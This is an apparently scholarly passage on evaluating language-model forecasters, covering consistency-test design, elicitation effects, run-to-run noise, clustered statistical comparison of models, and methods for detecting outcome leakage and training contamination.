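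A wrong rule also does more damage than a careless writer. ForecastBench has a template for questions on whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% "by the resolution date", with several dates for each question. If this means that the number reaches that level at any time before the date, a later date can only make a yes more likely, so the forecasts should never fall as the date gets later. If it means the number on the date itself, the forecasts can reasonably fall, since protests may surge and then subside. A program that used the first meaning when the second was intended would impose a false constraint on thousands of series.

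Generated questions can cover more varied subjects, but the model needs varied source material. Bosse and colleagues started from news articles and company reports because they found that language models repeat themselves when asked directly for a range of ideas. Generated questions may also give an advantage to forecasters from the same family as the model that wrote them, since those forecasters could find the wording more familiar or share the model's misreadings. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write tuples and as one of the forecasters under test, while Yuan and colleagues used Claude to write the questions and GPT-5.1 to answer them. A tester can measure this bias by having two companies' models write tuples from the same base questions, then checking whether each company's forecaster does relatively better on the tuples its own model wrote.

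A template gives a developer everything needed to train on the test. With published generation prompts, such as those of Paleka and colleagues, a developer can produce similar tuples but not the same ones. Only hand-written tuples that are kept secret give a developer nothing to copy.

### A mixed design

The three methods have mostly different weaknesses, so a test should use all of them. Rules suit relations that depend on numbers, such as price ranges, thresholds and successive deadlines, because a program can guarantee that the ranges meet without overlapping. A language model can write the negations, conjunctions and conditionals about news events, and a model from another company can verify them. These two methods produce most of the test, say 3,000 tuples across ten relation types.

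It is more practical to audit 59 random tuples of each type than to aim for 299 clean reviews per type, which would mean reading almost the entire set. If none of the 59 is faulty for any type, the upper bound on the fault rate is 5% for each type and, from all 590 reviews together, about 0.5% for the average across the ten types. The reviews take around 49 hours at five minutes per tuple. If a reviewed tuple is faulty, the tester should correct the instructions, regenerate all tuples of that type and audit a fresh sample. After the forecasters answer, someone reviews the tuples they failed.

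The third part is a small hand-written set of difficult relations, because recent models have become good at the easy ones. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 questions about whether two events together can be more likely than one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no mistakes, so such questions can't distinguish between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 5% wrong and Mistral Large 10%.

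The same five models did much worse on 96 dose-response questions, where a stronger cause should make its effect more likely. They got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of cases. These rates are too close together to rank the models, and debatable questions would also produce similar failure rates across models. Whether a larger dose makes an effect more likely depends on facts about the world, not on the rules of probability alone, so hand-written questions should use relations that are hard to satisfy but impossible to dispute.

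The law of total probability over several hidden causes is a good candidate. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies it to cases where the model has to infer the hidden cause from evidence in the prompt. The rule extends ExpEvidence from two cases to any number. Suppose a carmaker has halted a factory without saying why, and the question is whether it will reopen within three months. The writer defines three causes so that exactly one must be true, and the forecaster gives these answers:

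| Main cause of the halt | Probability of the cause | Probability of reopening, given the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage of parts | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A labour dispute | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 |

These answers imply a probability of 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.57 that the factory reopens. If the forecaster gives 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent by 0.13. To write these questions properly, the writer has to define the main cause for cases with both a shortage and a dispute. Generated partitions most often get this kind of detail wrong.

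Linked questions can also be about the order of events. The probabilities for "Will A happen before B?", "Will B happen before A?", "Will both happen on the same day?" and "Will neither happen by the deadline?" must add up to 1. The third question is easy to forget. The question writer also has to state that if only one of the events happens, it counts as coming first.

A second person should check every hand-written tuple by looking for scenarios in which the relation fails, without seeing the writer's explanation. About 100 tuples is manageable, but enough to detect only large differences between forecasters, since an observed violation rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The tester should report results on these tuples separately from the rest, because 100 difficult tuples would barely change an average over 3,000 easier ones.

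## Asking the questions and comparing models

A forecaster's consistency score depends on how the tester asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar could bring one model's inconsistency close to zero or raise it roughly tenfold by changing how they asked about the same events. Their stock-return experiment is the most thorough evidence on how to run a consistency test.

### The stock-return experiment

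The researchers drew 50 trading dates at random and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they asked for the probabilities of the same 14 next-day events, one per prompt. Each prompt included the stock's last 60 daily returns but not the company's name. Each question went into a new session with no access to the other questions or answers, because this is how separate users ask chatbots questions. The researchers tested 15 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they used to test most of the variations.

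GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15 models. Its mean guaranteed profit (the linear-program score) was 0.0021 per unit of stake (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0027), about forty times the most that rounding could produce. The profit was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with a mean of 0.199. The profit equals the largest correction that any answer needs to make the set consistent, so in a typical set of Mistral's 14 answers, at least one needed to change by about 20 percentage points.

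The models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of almost a hundred. Among the 105 possible pairs of the 15 models, the 95% interval for the difference in consistency excluded zero for 101 pairs, but the interval for the difference in accuracy did so for only 32. Luck probably explains much of this contrast. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, and chance in the outcomes affects every Brier score but no consistency score. The two rankings still broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

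Events that connect two stocks or two days were harder to forecast consistently. When the researchers added 16 joint events, such as "stock A falls slightly and stock B rises sharply", to the separate events for two stocks, the mean profit rose by 0.0024. Adding a question can never lower this score, so part of the rise could come from the larger number of questions. The researchers therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four single events and four joint ones. In the "linked" sets, some of the joint events (all four for two stocks, two of the four for two days) added up to one of the single events, which gave the model one more equation to satisfy. In the "dispersed" sets, no joint events did. Profit was higher on the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days. A test of only isolated pairs will therefore make a model look more consistent than a dense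 set of related questions would.

### One question per session

Andrews and Sarkar changed one feature of the prompt at a time and compared the results with GPT-OSS-120B's baseline.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one prompt | Almost zero, about what rounding would produce |
| An event and its negation in one prompt | Lower |
| Two events in one prompt, neither implying the other | Higher |
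| How often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Instructions to count past returns, then adjust by judgement | Much higher |
| The company's name | Slightly higher |
| The company's name and a news headline | Much higher |
| Average of five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| An irrelevant note from the user | Higher for most notes, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant notes were single sentences, such as a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note that the user felt optimistic and one that the user's "gut" put the probability at 70%. An anchor like the one in the second note can cause inconsistency by pulling the answers for both an event and its negation towards 70%, so that they add up to more than 100%.

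When a model is given all the events together, it can make the numbers add up before it answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports the same effect on ForecastBench questions. The researchers built 30 sets of related questions and put them to three models. For almost every combination of model and rule, answers given in separate chats contradicted each other in more than half the sets. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, in one of the 30. The models can evidently apply the rules, but they lack a stable set of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

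Newer models show a smaller effect of the same kind. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models about invented people, for example how likely a keen birdwatcher is to drive a lorry, and how likely he is to drive a lorry and belong to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the two statements in separate calls, they put the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to the simple one, than when they rated both in one call.

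Asking related questions together doesn't necessarily improve the forecasts. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) studied models that fill in unknown values from a few observations. When asked for all the values at once, the models based later answers on their earlier ones. The answers were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the data. Similarly, a forecaster that makes a poor guess for "the party wins" and subtracts it from 1 to get "the party doesn't win" gives two forecasts that are consistent but poor.

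The questions of a tuple must therefore not share a session or memory, unless the tester wants to measure joint answering. A new chat window isn't always enough, because some products store earlier conversations and some agents keep notes or a summary of their beliefs on disk. The tester has to switch off or erase this memory between questions. Testing joint answering is reasonable if users will see the forecasts as a set, but those scores belong in a separate table.

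Search creates a subtler link between questions. If a forecaster answers "Will the minister resign?" on Monday and "Will the minister stay?" on Friday, news from the days in between can make two sensible answers add up to more or less than 1. The tester should ask all the questions of a tuple within a short time, ideally within the hour. Even then, differently worded questions lead to different searches, so the forecaster may read different articles for each. To find out how much of the inconsistency comes from the articles, a tester can store one set and give it to the forecaster for every question in the tuple. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses stored evidence in this way. It treats the search source, the memory and the model as separate components and replays the same evidence while changing one of the others. The result with live search is still the main one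 for a product that searches, since its users get live search too. (Search can also reveal outcomes, which is a separate problem.)

### Random variation and systematic inconsistency

A forecaster whose answers to the same question vary between runs will break consistency rules by chance. Suppose its probabilities for an event and its negation are right on average but vary independently between runs, each with a standard deviation of s. Their sum then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. For events near 50%, the pair fails the arbitrage threshold when the sum differs from 1 by about 0.10 or more.

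Two papers report how much forecasting agents vary. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 forecasting pipeline five times on 50 Polymarket questions and found a mean standard deviation of 0.041 per question. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had a spread of 0.094 on market questions. The spread fell to 0.030 when the agent kept a structured summary of its evidence and current probability as it searched. The failure rates below are calculations from these spreads and assume that all events are near 50%, errors are normally distributed and the forecaster has no systematic inconsistency.

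| Forecaster | Standard deviation | Negation pairs failing, one answer each | Negation pairs failing, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent with summary | 0.030 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 pipeline | 0.041 | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent without summary | 0.094 | 45% | 9% |

In a test that marks answers right or wrong, random variation in the answers makes the score less precise but doesn't change its expected value. In a consistency test, the same variation also makes the score worse, because a gap in either direction counts as a violation. A noisy forecaster can therefore look systematically inconsistent, and asking more questions won't correct this.

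The remedy is to repeat identical questions, each time in a new session. In this invented example, a tester asks each of two negation pairs five times. Each figure is the gap for one repeat, which is the sum of the pair's two answers minus 1.

| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
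| B | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.043 |

The pairs look the same after one run. After five runs, pair A has a stable gap of 0.10, while pair B's gap is no larger than chance would produce. The tester can estimate the square of the systematic gap by squaring the mean gap and subtracting the square of its standard error. For pair A this gives 0.0099, or a gap of just under 0.10. For pair B the result is negative, so there is no sign of a systematic gap. The tester should keep negative values when averaging over many pairs, because setting them to zero would make the forecaster look more inconsistent than it is.

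Real forecasters differ widely in how much of their inconsistency is random. In Andrews and Sarkar's baseline, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, so averaging had little randomness to remove. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster reduced violations by 42% on negations and partitions and by 53% on ladders. The difference probably has to do with search. The stock prompts contained all the evidence, while the GPT-5.1 forecaster searched for news, and each run could find different articles. A tester therefore has to measure the noise level of each forecaster separately.

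Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random errors into fixed ones. If a model would answer 0.60 in most runs and 0.40 in the rest, a low temperature may produce 0.60 every time, which hides the uncertainty without removing it. Answers can also vary at low temperatures, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of GPT-4o-mini runs at temperature zero. The tester should use the temperature that users will have.

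Averaging several runs also produces a different forecaster from a single run. If the product gives users a single run, its score should come from single runs, with the systematic part of the inconsistency reported alongside. If the product averages ten runs internally, each average of ten counts as one answer.

### The form of the answer

The same model can give very different probabilities for one event depending on the answer format. *Probability Contracts* tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities for a decision, on the small invented worlds. Jev can answer a yes/no question directly or divide 100% between the options "yes" and "no". The probabilities from the two formats differed by 0.19 on average. Exact repeats of the direct question differed by only 0.02, which suggests that the larger gap is not just noise.

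Answers to related questions can also disagree when one form involves an extra step. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) had Jev and another decision system, Laya, sort texts into broad categories and, in a separate question, into specific ones. The probabilities of the specific categories within each broad category should add up to that category's probability. To make them agree, Jev would have had to move an average of 22% to 35% of its total probability, depending on the dataset, and Laya 42% to 69%. The wording and the number of options also differed between the two questions, so the gap can't all be attributed to faulty arithmetic.

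Verbal answers are even less interchangeable with numbers. In an experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" when asked whether one business model was better than another, but leaned towards "yes" when asked for a probability. Asking for more detail can also change the answer. In problems with a known solution, Jhang found that asking for weights along with several estimates increased the error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a plain average changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request had altered the estimates.

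All the questions in a tuple should therefore use the same form, scale and instructions, and their prompts should leave out any wording the question doesn't need, even if it looks harmless. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency in answers to questions about a single stock when the prompt also showed the returns of a second one.

Answers also need enough decimal places. Rounding can shift each one by half of the last unit, so a sum of m answers with d decimals can miss its target by m × ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. In whole percentages, that is 0.01 for a negation pair and 0.05 for a partition into ten outcomes. Joy's largest set had 150 categories, and with Jev's two decimals the rounding allowance was 0.75, so a check on that sum could detect almost nothing. Four decimals, as Andrews and Sarkar requested, avoid the problem in sets of ordinary size.

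### Reasoning limits, refusals and retries

Reasoning models need enough tokens (word pieces) to finish reasoning and give an answer. In *Probability Contracts*, a small open model was limited to 160 reasoning tokens. It hit the limit on all 5,000 requests and never returned a valid probability. Andrews and Sarkar allowed 8,192 tokens and used each provider's default reasoning setting. The defaults reflect what most users get, but they can mean long reasoning for one model and hardly any for another. Running the same model with reasoning on and off tests whether reasoning helps.

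Retrying requests that fail for technical reasons does no harm. About 1.2% of Andrews and Sarkar's requests to GPT-OSS-120B needed at least one retry, mostly because of rate limits and server errors. But if the model refuses or the tester finds an answer implausible, repeating the question until a "reasonable" number appears would select for consistency. A fair rule is to fix the number of retries in advance (Jhang allowed one) and keep the first valid answer.

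Recording a missing answer as 50% can make a broken forecaster look perfectly consistent. If both questions of a negation pair fail, the recorded answers add up to exactly 1, as consistent answers should. One agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* submitted a forecast on only 6.2% of market questions, and its failed runs defaulted to 0.5, so the paper left out that comparison.

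Leaving out incomplete tuples is better, but it can discard many of them. If 5% of answers are missing at random, 18.5% of tuples with four questions are incomplete. Refusals are also rarely random. A model may refuse a question about whether a politician will be assassinated but answer one about whether the politician will survive the year. The tester should remove an incomplete tuple for every model in a comparison, then recalculate with the missing answers set to the values most and then least favourable to the model. In one of Jhang's comparisons, a single incomplete item out of 90 determined whether the interval excluded zero.

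### Comparing models on the same tuples

Some tuples are hard for every model. If two models answer different tuples, the one with the easier set may win. If they answer the same ones, the tester can subtract one model's violation from the other's on each tuple, and much of the shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, testing both models on the same questions gives half the variance in their score difference that separate samples would. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from a programming test with 164 problems. For typical pairs of models, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 percentage points with separate samples, 8 with the same problems, and between 2 and 4 when repeated answers to those problems are also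 averaged.

Repeats help less when the tester wants an interval for one model's score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) calculated that even unlimited repeats would narrow such an interval by only about 14% for the median model on a coding test, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. In a paired comparison, some of that uncertainty cancels out, so random variation between runs makes up a larger share of the rest.

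The interval also has to allow for tuples that aren't independent. Two base questions can produce an And, an Or, an AndOr, a But and a Cond tuple, and one bad answer to P may cause violations in all five. Questions written from the same news story are also related, as are questions about different stocks on a day when the market crashes. An ordinary standard error ignores this dependence and is too small. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that a standard error that allowed for the grouping was three times as large as the ordinary one. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research ideas in groups of six pairs, allowing for the groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%.

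Miller's formula for a paired comparison with groups, or clusters, can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ).

Here d_ic is the difference between two models' violations on tuple i of cluster c, d̄ is the mean difference and n is the number of tuples. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. Suppose three events have two tuples each, with differences of 0.05 and 0.05, 0.00 and 0.02, and −0.01 and 0.01. The mean is 0.02. The deviations add up to 0.06, −0.02 and −0.04 for the three events, which gives a standard error of 0.0125. Treating the six tuples as independent gives 0.0103. (A real test needs dozens of clusters for the formula to be reliable.)

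A bootstrap can do this without a formula. The tester draws events at random with replacement, takes every tuple and repeated answer that belongs to them, and calculates the difference between the models. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses this method for accuracy, keeping all five forecasts of each question together. Andrews and Sarkar resampled whole dates 20,000 times, keeping both stocks from each date together. Their 100 stock-days therefore provide 50 independent units.

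For news questions, the right cluster is usually the story or the original article. A tuple that combines two stories belongs to two clusters, and neither method handles this in its simple form. It is easier to avoid the overlap when building the test, by pairing base questions only within a group of related stories and treating each group as a cluster.

Comparing many models creates false positives. With 105 pairs of equally good models, about five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. This hardly matters for Andrews and Sarkar's 101 differences in consistency, but a few of the 32 in accuracy could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction to all the pairs, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/105, or about 0.0005, the next below 0.05/104, and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple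 Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits all the models together, with a term for each cluster.

Even a clear difference between models applies only to the protocol used to measure it. Andrews and Sarkar questioned all 15 models in the same way and have not shown that the ranking would stay the same if the models were questioned differently. A tester can check this with little extra work by rerunning the two or three leading models with a second wording of the prompt.

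### What a report of results must state

- The exact version of each model, the provider, and the dates on which it answered.
- The full prompt, including the system prompt, the form of the answer, the number of decimals and any limits on the probabilities.
- Whether every question had its own session, and what memory, notes or earlier answers the forecaster could read.
- Whether the forecaster could search, with which tools, and whether the evidence was live or stored.
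- The reasoning setting, the temperature and the token limit.
- The number of answers per question, how much they varied, and whether averaging came before or after scoring.
- The rule for retries, and the number of refusals, invalid answers and incomplete tuples for each model.
- The number of tuples of each relation type, the number of independent events or dates behind them, and how many tuples the tester removed as faulty.
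- The scoring rule and its threshold, with results for each relation type as well as the average.
- The score of a forecaster that answers 50% to everything on the same tuples.
- For each pair of models, the difference on their common tuples with a clustered 95% interval, the number of pairs compared and any correction for it.
- The individual answers, or a reason for withholding them, such as keeping the questions secret.

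## Detecting whether the model has already seen the outcomes or the questions

If every event in a test is still open when the forecaster answers, no outcome can leak. But testers need resolved questions to compare consistency with Brier scores, and events in a published set resolve while people are still using it. In both cases, the tester has to look for signs that the model had access to the outcomes. The questions themselves can leak even when every event is open, because a developer can train on any published file.

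### How outcomes get into a test of past events

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which Paleka, Goel and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, traces outcome leaks to date-limited search, unreliable knowledge cutoffs and the choice of questions.

The choice of questions can give away an answer even to a model that has never read that answer. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by the time of the test. A forecaster that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is no. It can then pass the consistency check by deduction alone, answering 0 to the question and 1 to its negation.

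When a question has already resolved but its deadline is still far off, the deadline gives away that the answer is yes. One example, from a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early and needed no forecasting. A tester can avoid this by keeping a past event only if either answer could have become certain by the date of the test. Every event in a tuple has to meet this condition.

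Questions written after the event can also give away their answers. One generated dataset asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless a body had been found there. Paleka, Goel and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific to have been asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes/no questions right.

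A stated cutoff can be too early, as GPT-4o's may have been, or too late. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model, for statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff.

### Auditing what the forecaster retrieved

Many backtests use a search engine's date filter to keep out later information. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, with results limited to January to September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

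Correctly dated pages can also hint at later events, because search engines rank them using current knowledge. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 brought up pages about American politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Removing pages that contain later information doesn't solve this problem, because the hint comes from which pages appear.

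El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often search engines' date filters let through later information. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to pages dated before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model given the answer then scored each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

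| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page giving a major clue | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages had changed since publication, such as a database of missile launches that went online in 2017 and was still adding launches in 2023. Others were old articles with links to recent news in the sidebar. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an outcome by what it omits. If a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, the forecaster can infer that there wasn't one by 2024.

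The leaks had a large effect on accuracy. On 93 questions from 2025, a forecaster had a Brier score of 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no search. With pages that gave major clues or the answer itself, its score was 0.108. Most forecasters read far fewer than 100 pages per question, so they would meet a leak less often than the table suggests. The scoring model also made mistakes. It agreed with people on 76% of the 134 pages that both scored, though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

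To audit a forecaster, a tester stores every page the forecaster reads, has another model flag information from after the cutoff date, and checks a sample by hand. A filter can also remove such pages before the forecaster reads them. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that is given each search result and the cutoff date but not the question, so it can't favour results that support the right answer. The paper's audit found later information in 1.37% of the results that passed the filter. A forecaster in this benchmark can receive up to 20 results per question. If leaks were independent, about 24% (1 − 0.9863²⁰) of forecasts that used all 20 would include at least one leak. The real share is probably lower, because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions.

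A test that avoids leaks in training can still have leaks through search. Yuan and colleagues used only questions published after GPT-5.1's cutoff, but they relied on a date filter from the search company Perplexity, and El Lahib and colleagues didn't audit that filter. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends that studies list the leakage routes that remain open, which in this case would include the search filter.

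### Asking the model what happened

The simplest way to check whether a model has already seen an outcome is to turn off search, name the event and ask how it turned out. A correct answer with details that nobody could guess is strong evidence of leakage. A denial proves little, since GPT-4o responded that it had no information about a meeting until researchers changed the cutoff date in its prompt.

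Yes/no answers are harder to interpret because a model can guess well without knowing the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a calendar quarter, such as the third quarter of 2014, and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen yes than to a randomly chosen no. Random guessing gives 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024. When the researchers asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, models with no access to the answers reached 0.79.

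The right comparison is therefore with a model whose training text predates the outcomes, tested on the same questions. On the growth question, models restricted to text from before each year scored 0.48, and seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven did clearly better than the restricted models. But the restricted models are small, with about 1.5 billion parameters, so size may explain some of the difference.

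Telling a model to forget doesn't fully remove the contamination either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of this gap. The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. Reasoning models mentioned nothing from after 2023 in 98.8% of cases, but their remaining gap in Brier score was 0.097, against 0.067 for the other models. Reading the reasoning, a check that *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) builds into its forecasting method, can therefore miss leaks.

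### Looking for a break at the cutoff

If a model has memorized outcomes, its performance should drop on questions resolved after its training data ends. The tester sorts the questions by the date the answer became public, then plots the average Brier score and the average confidence (the forecasts' distance from 50%) for each month. Comparing the averages before and after the training cutoff isn't enough, because even a model that hasn't memorized outcomes has more information about the period just before its cutoff than about later months.

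Zhang and Stadie showed that the simple comparison can be misleading. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, which an auditor would have mistaken for leakage. They also proved that a tester can't distinguish leakage from legitimate recent knowledge using scores alone, no matter how many questions are added.

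One way to detect a leak is to look for a sudden jump in the model's scores at its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so the tester fits the scores on each side and measures the gap between the two fits at the cutoff. Another option is to take the change in the model's scores from before to after the cutoff and subtract the same change in a second model that has no leak but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. A poorly chosen second model can create a false alarm. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leak in one model rose to 0.055, though a better-matched second model showed no significant leak.

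A test of the method used two copies of a model trained on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The copy with the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 in Brier score, and the other showed 0.012. The true effect on the affected questions averaged only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so that copy learned to lean towards no, which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump look bigger. The method can therefore detect a leak but may get its size wrong by a factor of two.

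Among current models, one jump appeared at GPT-5.5's cutoff of December 2025. It was 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) when GPT-5.5 was compared with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models made before the outcomes existed. Compared with other companies' models, the jump was only 0.034 and not significant. Three other leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs, but the test could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so smaller leaks could have gone unnoticed.

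A flat plot is even weaker evidence against contamination when a language model wrote the questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev et al., 2025) tested models on questions made from mathematics and physics papers published before and after the models' cutoffs. Eight models did better on the later papers, by 2.2 percentage points on average, when a language model had turned the papers into problems. But when the questions were blanks to fill in from the papers' abstracts, performance mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models in one set. Rewriting had hidden the models' exposure to the earlier papers, though it may hide less in forecasting, because a model learns an election result from thousands of articles and can recognize the election under almost any wording.

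One can make the same plot for a consistency test by replacing Brier scores with violations. If outcomes have leaked, violations should jump just after the cutoff.

### Tests for look-ahead bias

In finance, look-ahead bias means that a backtest uses information that wasn't available at the time. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) tests whether a model's memory improves its forecasts.

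One test begins by giving the model a company's name and a date, and asking whether the share price went "up" or "down" that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. The sum of the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down" is its lookahead propensity, or LAP. For 29 July 2020, the day Kodak's shares soared after news of a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 0.9999 without seeing any news. LAP is high for dates in the training period and falls almost to zero after the cutoff.

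The researchers then have the model forecast returns from news headlines and fit a regression:

return = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP).

If d is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the model's output suggests that it remembers the outcome, which is the sign of look-ahead bias. In the paper's data, raising LAP by one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. Famous events could produce the same pattern if they are both easier to remember and easier to forecast, but that should also happen after the cutoff, and the effect disappeared for those dates.

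Memory doesn't always have a measurable effect on forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues had models read Federal Reserve documents and fed the results into forecasts of economic growth. Forecast errors with models that had memory of later events ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with a model that had none. With only 50 quarters of data, the smallest reductions the test could reliably detect were 8.8% to 13.1%.

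For a consistency test, the tester can ask the recall question about each past event, then compare the model's consistency violations on events its answers indicate it recalls with those on the rest. The tester doesn't need to know the outcomes, but does need either the model's token probabilities or enough repeated answers to each question to count how often the model answers "unknown".

### Membership inference

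Membership inference uses token probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in the training data. A common method, Min-K%, takes the least likely 20% of the tokens in a text and averages their log probabilities. If even these tokens are fairly likely, the text may have been in the training data.

The method looked successful in early tests because the texts the model had seen were older than those it hadn't. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that a classifier can separate such sets by recognizing older writing, without using the model. On one benchmark of Wikipedia articles, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the "seen" texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that the method's scores also separate held-out Wikipedia articles from newer ones, though the model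 had seen neither, so the scores reflected when a text was written rather than whether the model had seen it.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by stopping partway through a model's randomly ordered training data and comparing text from before and after that point. Six methods had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, no better than guessing. A method that takes much more computation does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 small models to learn how scores differ with and without a given text in the training data. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions.

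Results from financial forecasting are no better. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used the scores to tell which of seven models had a given date in its training data, and got AUCs of up to 0.99. After they adjusted for each model's usual score level, the AUCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, which is close to chance. The first version of the paper claimed that filtering forecasts by these scores improved trading results by 49%, but the second version withdrew the claim.

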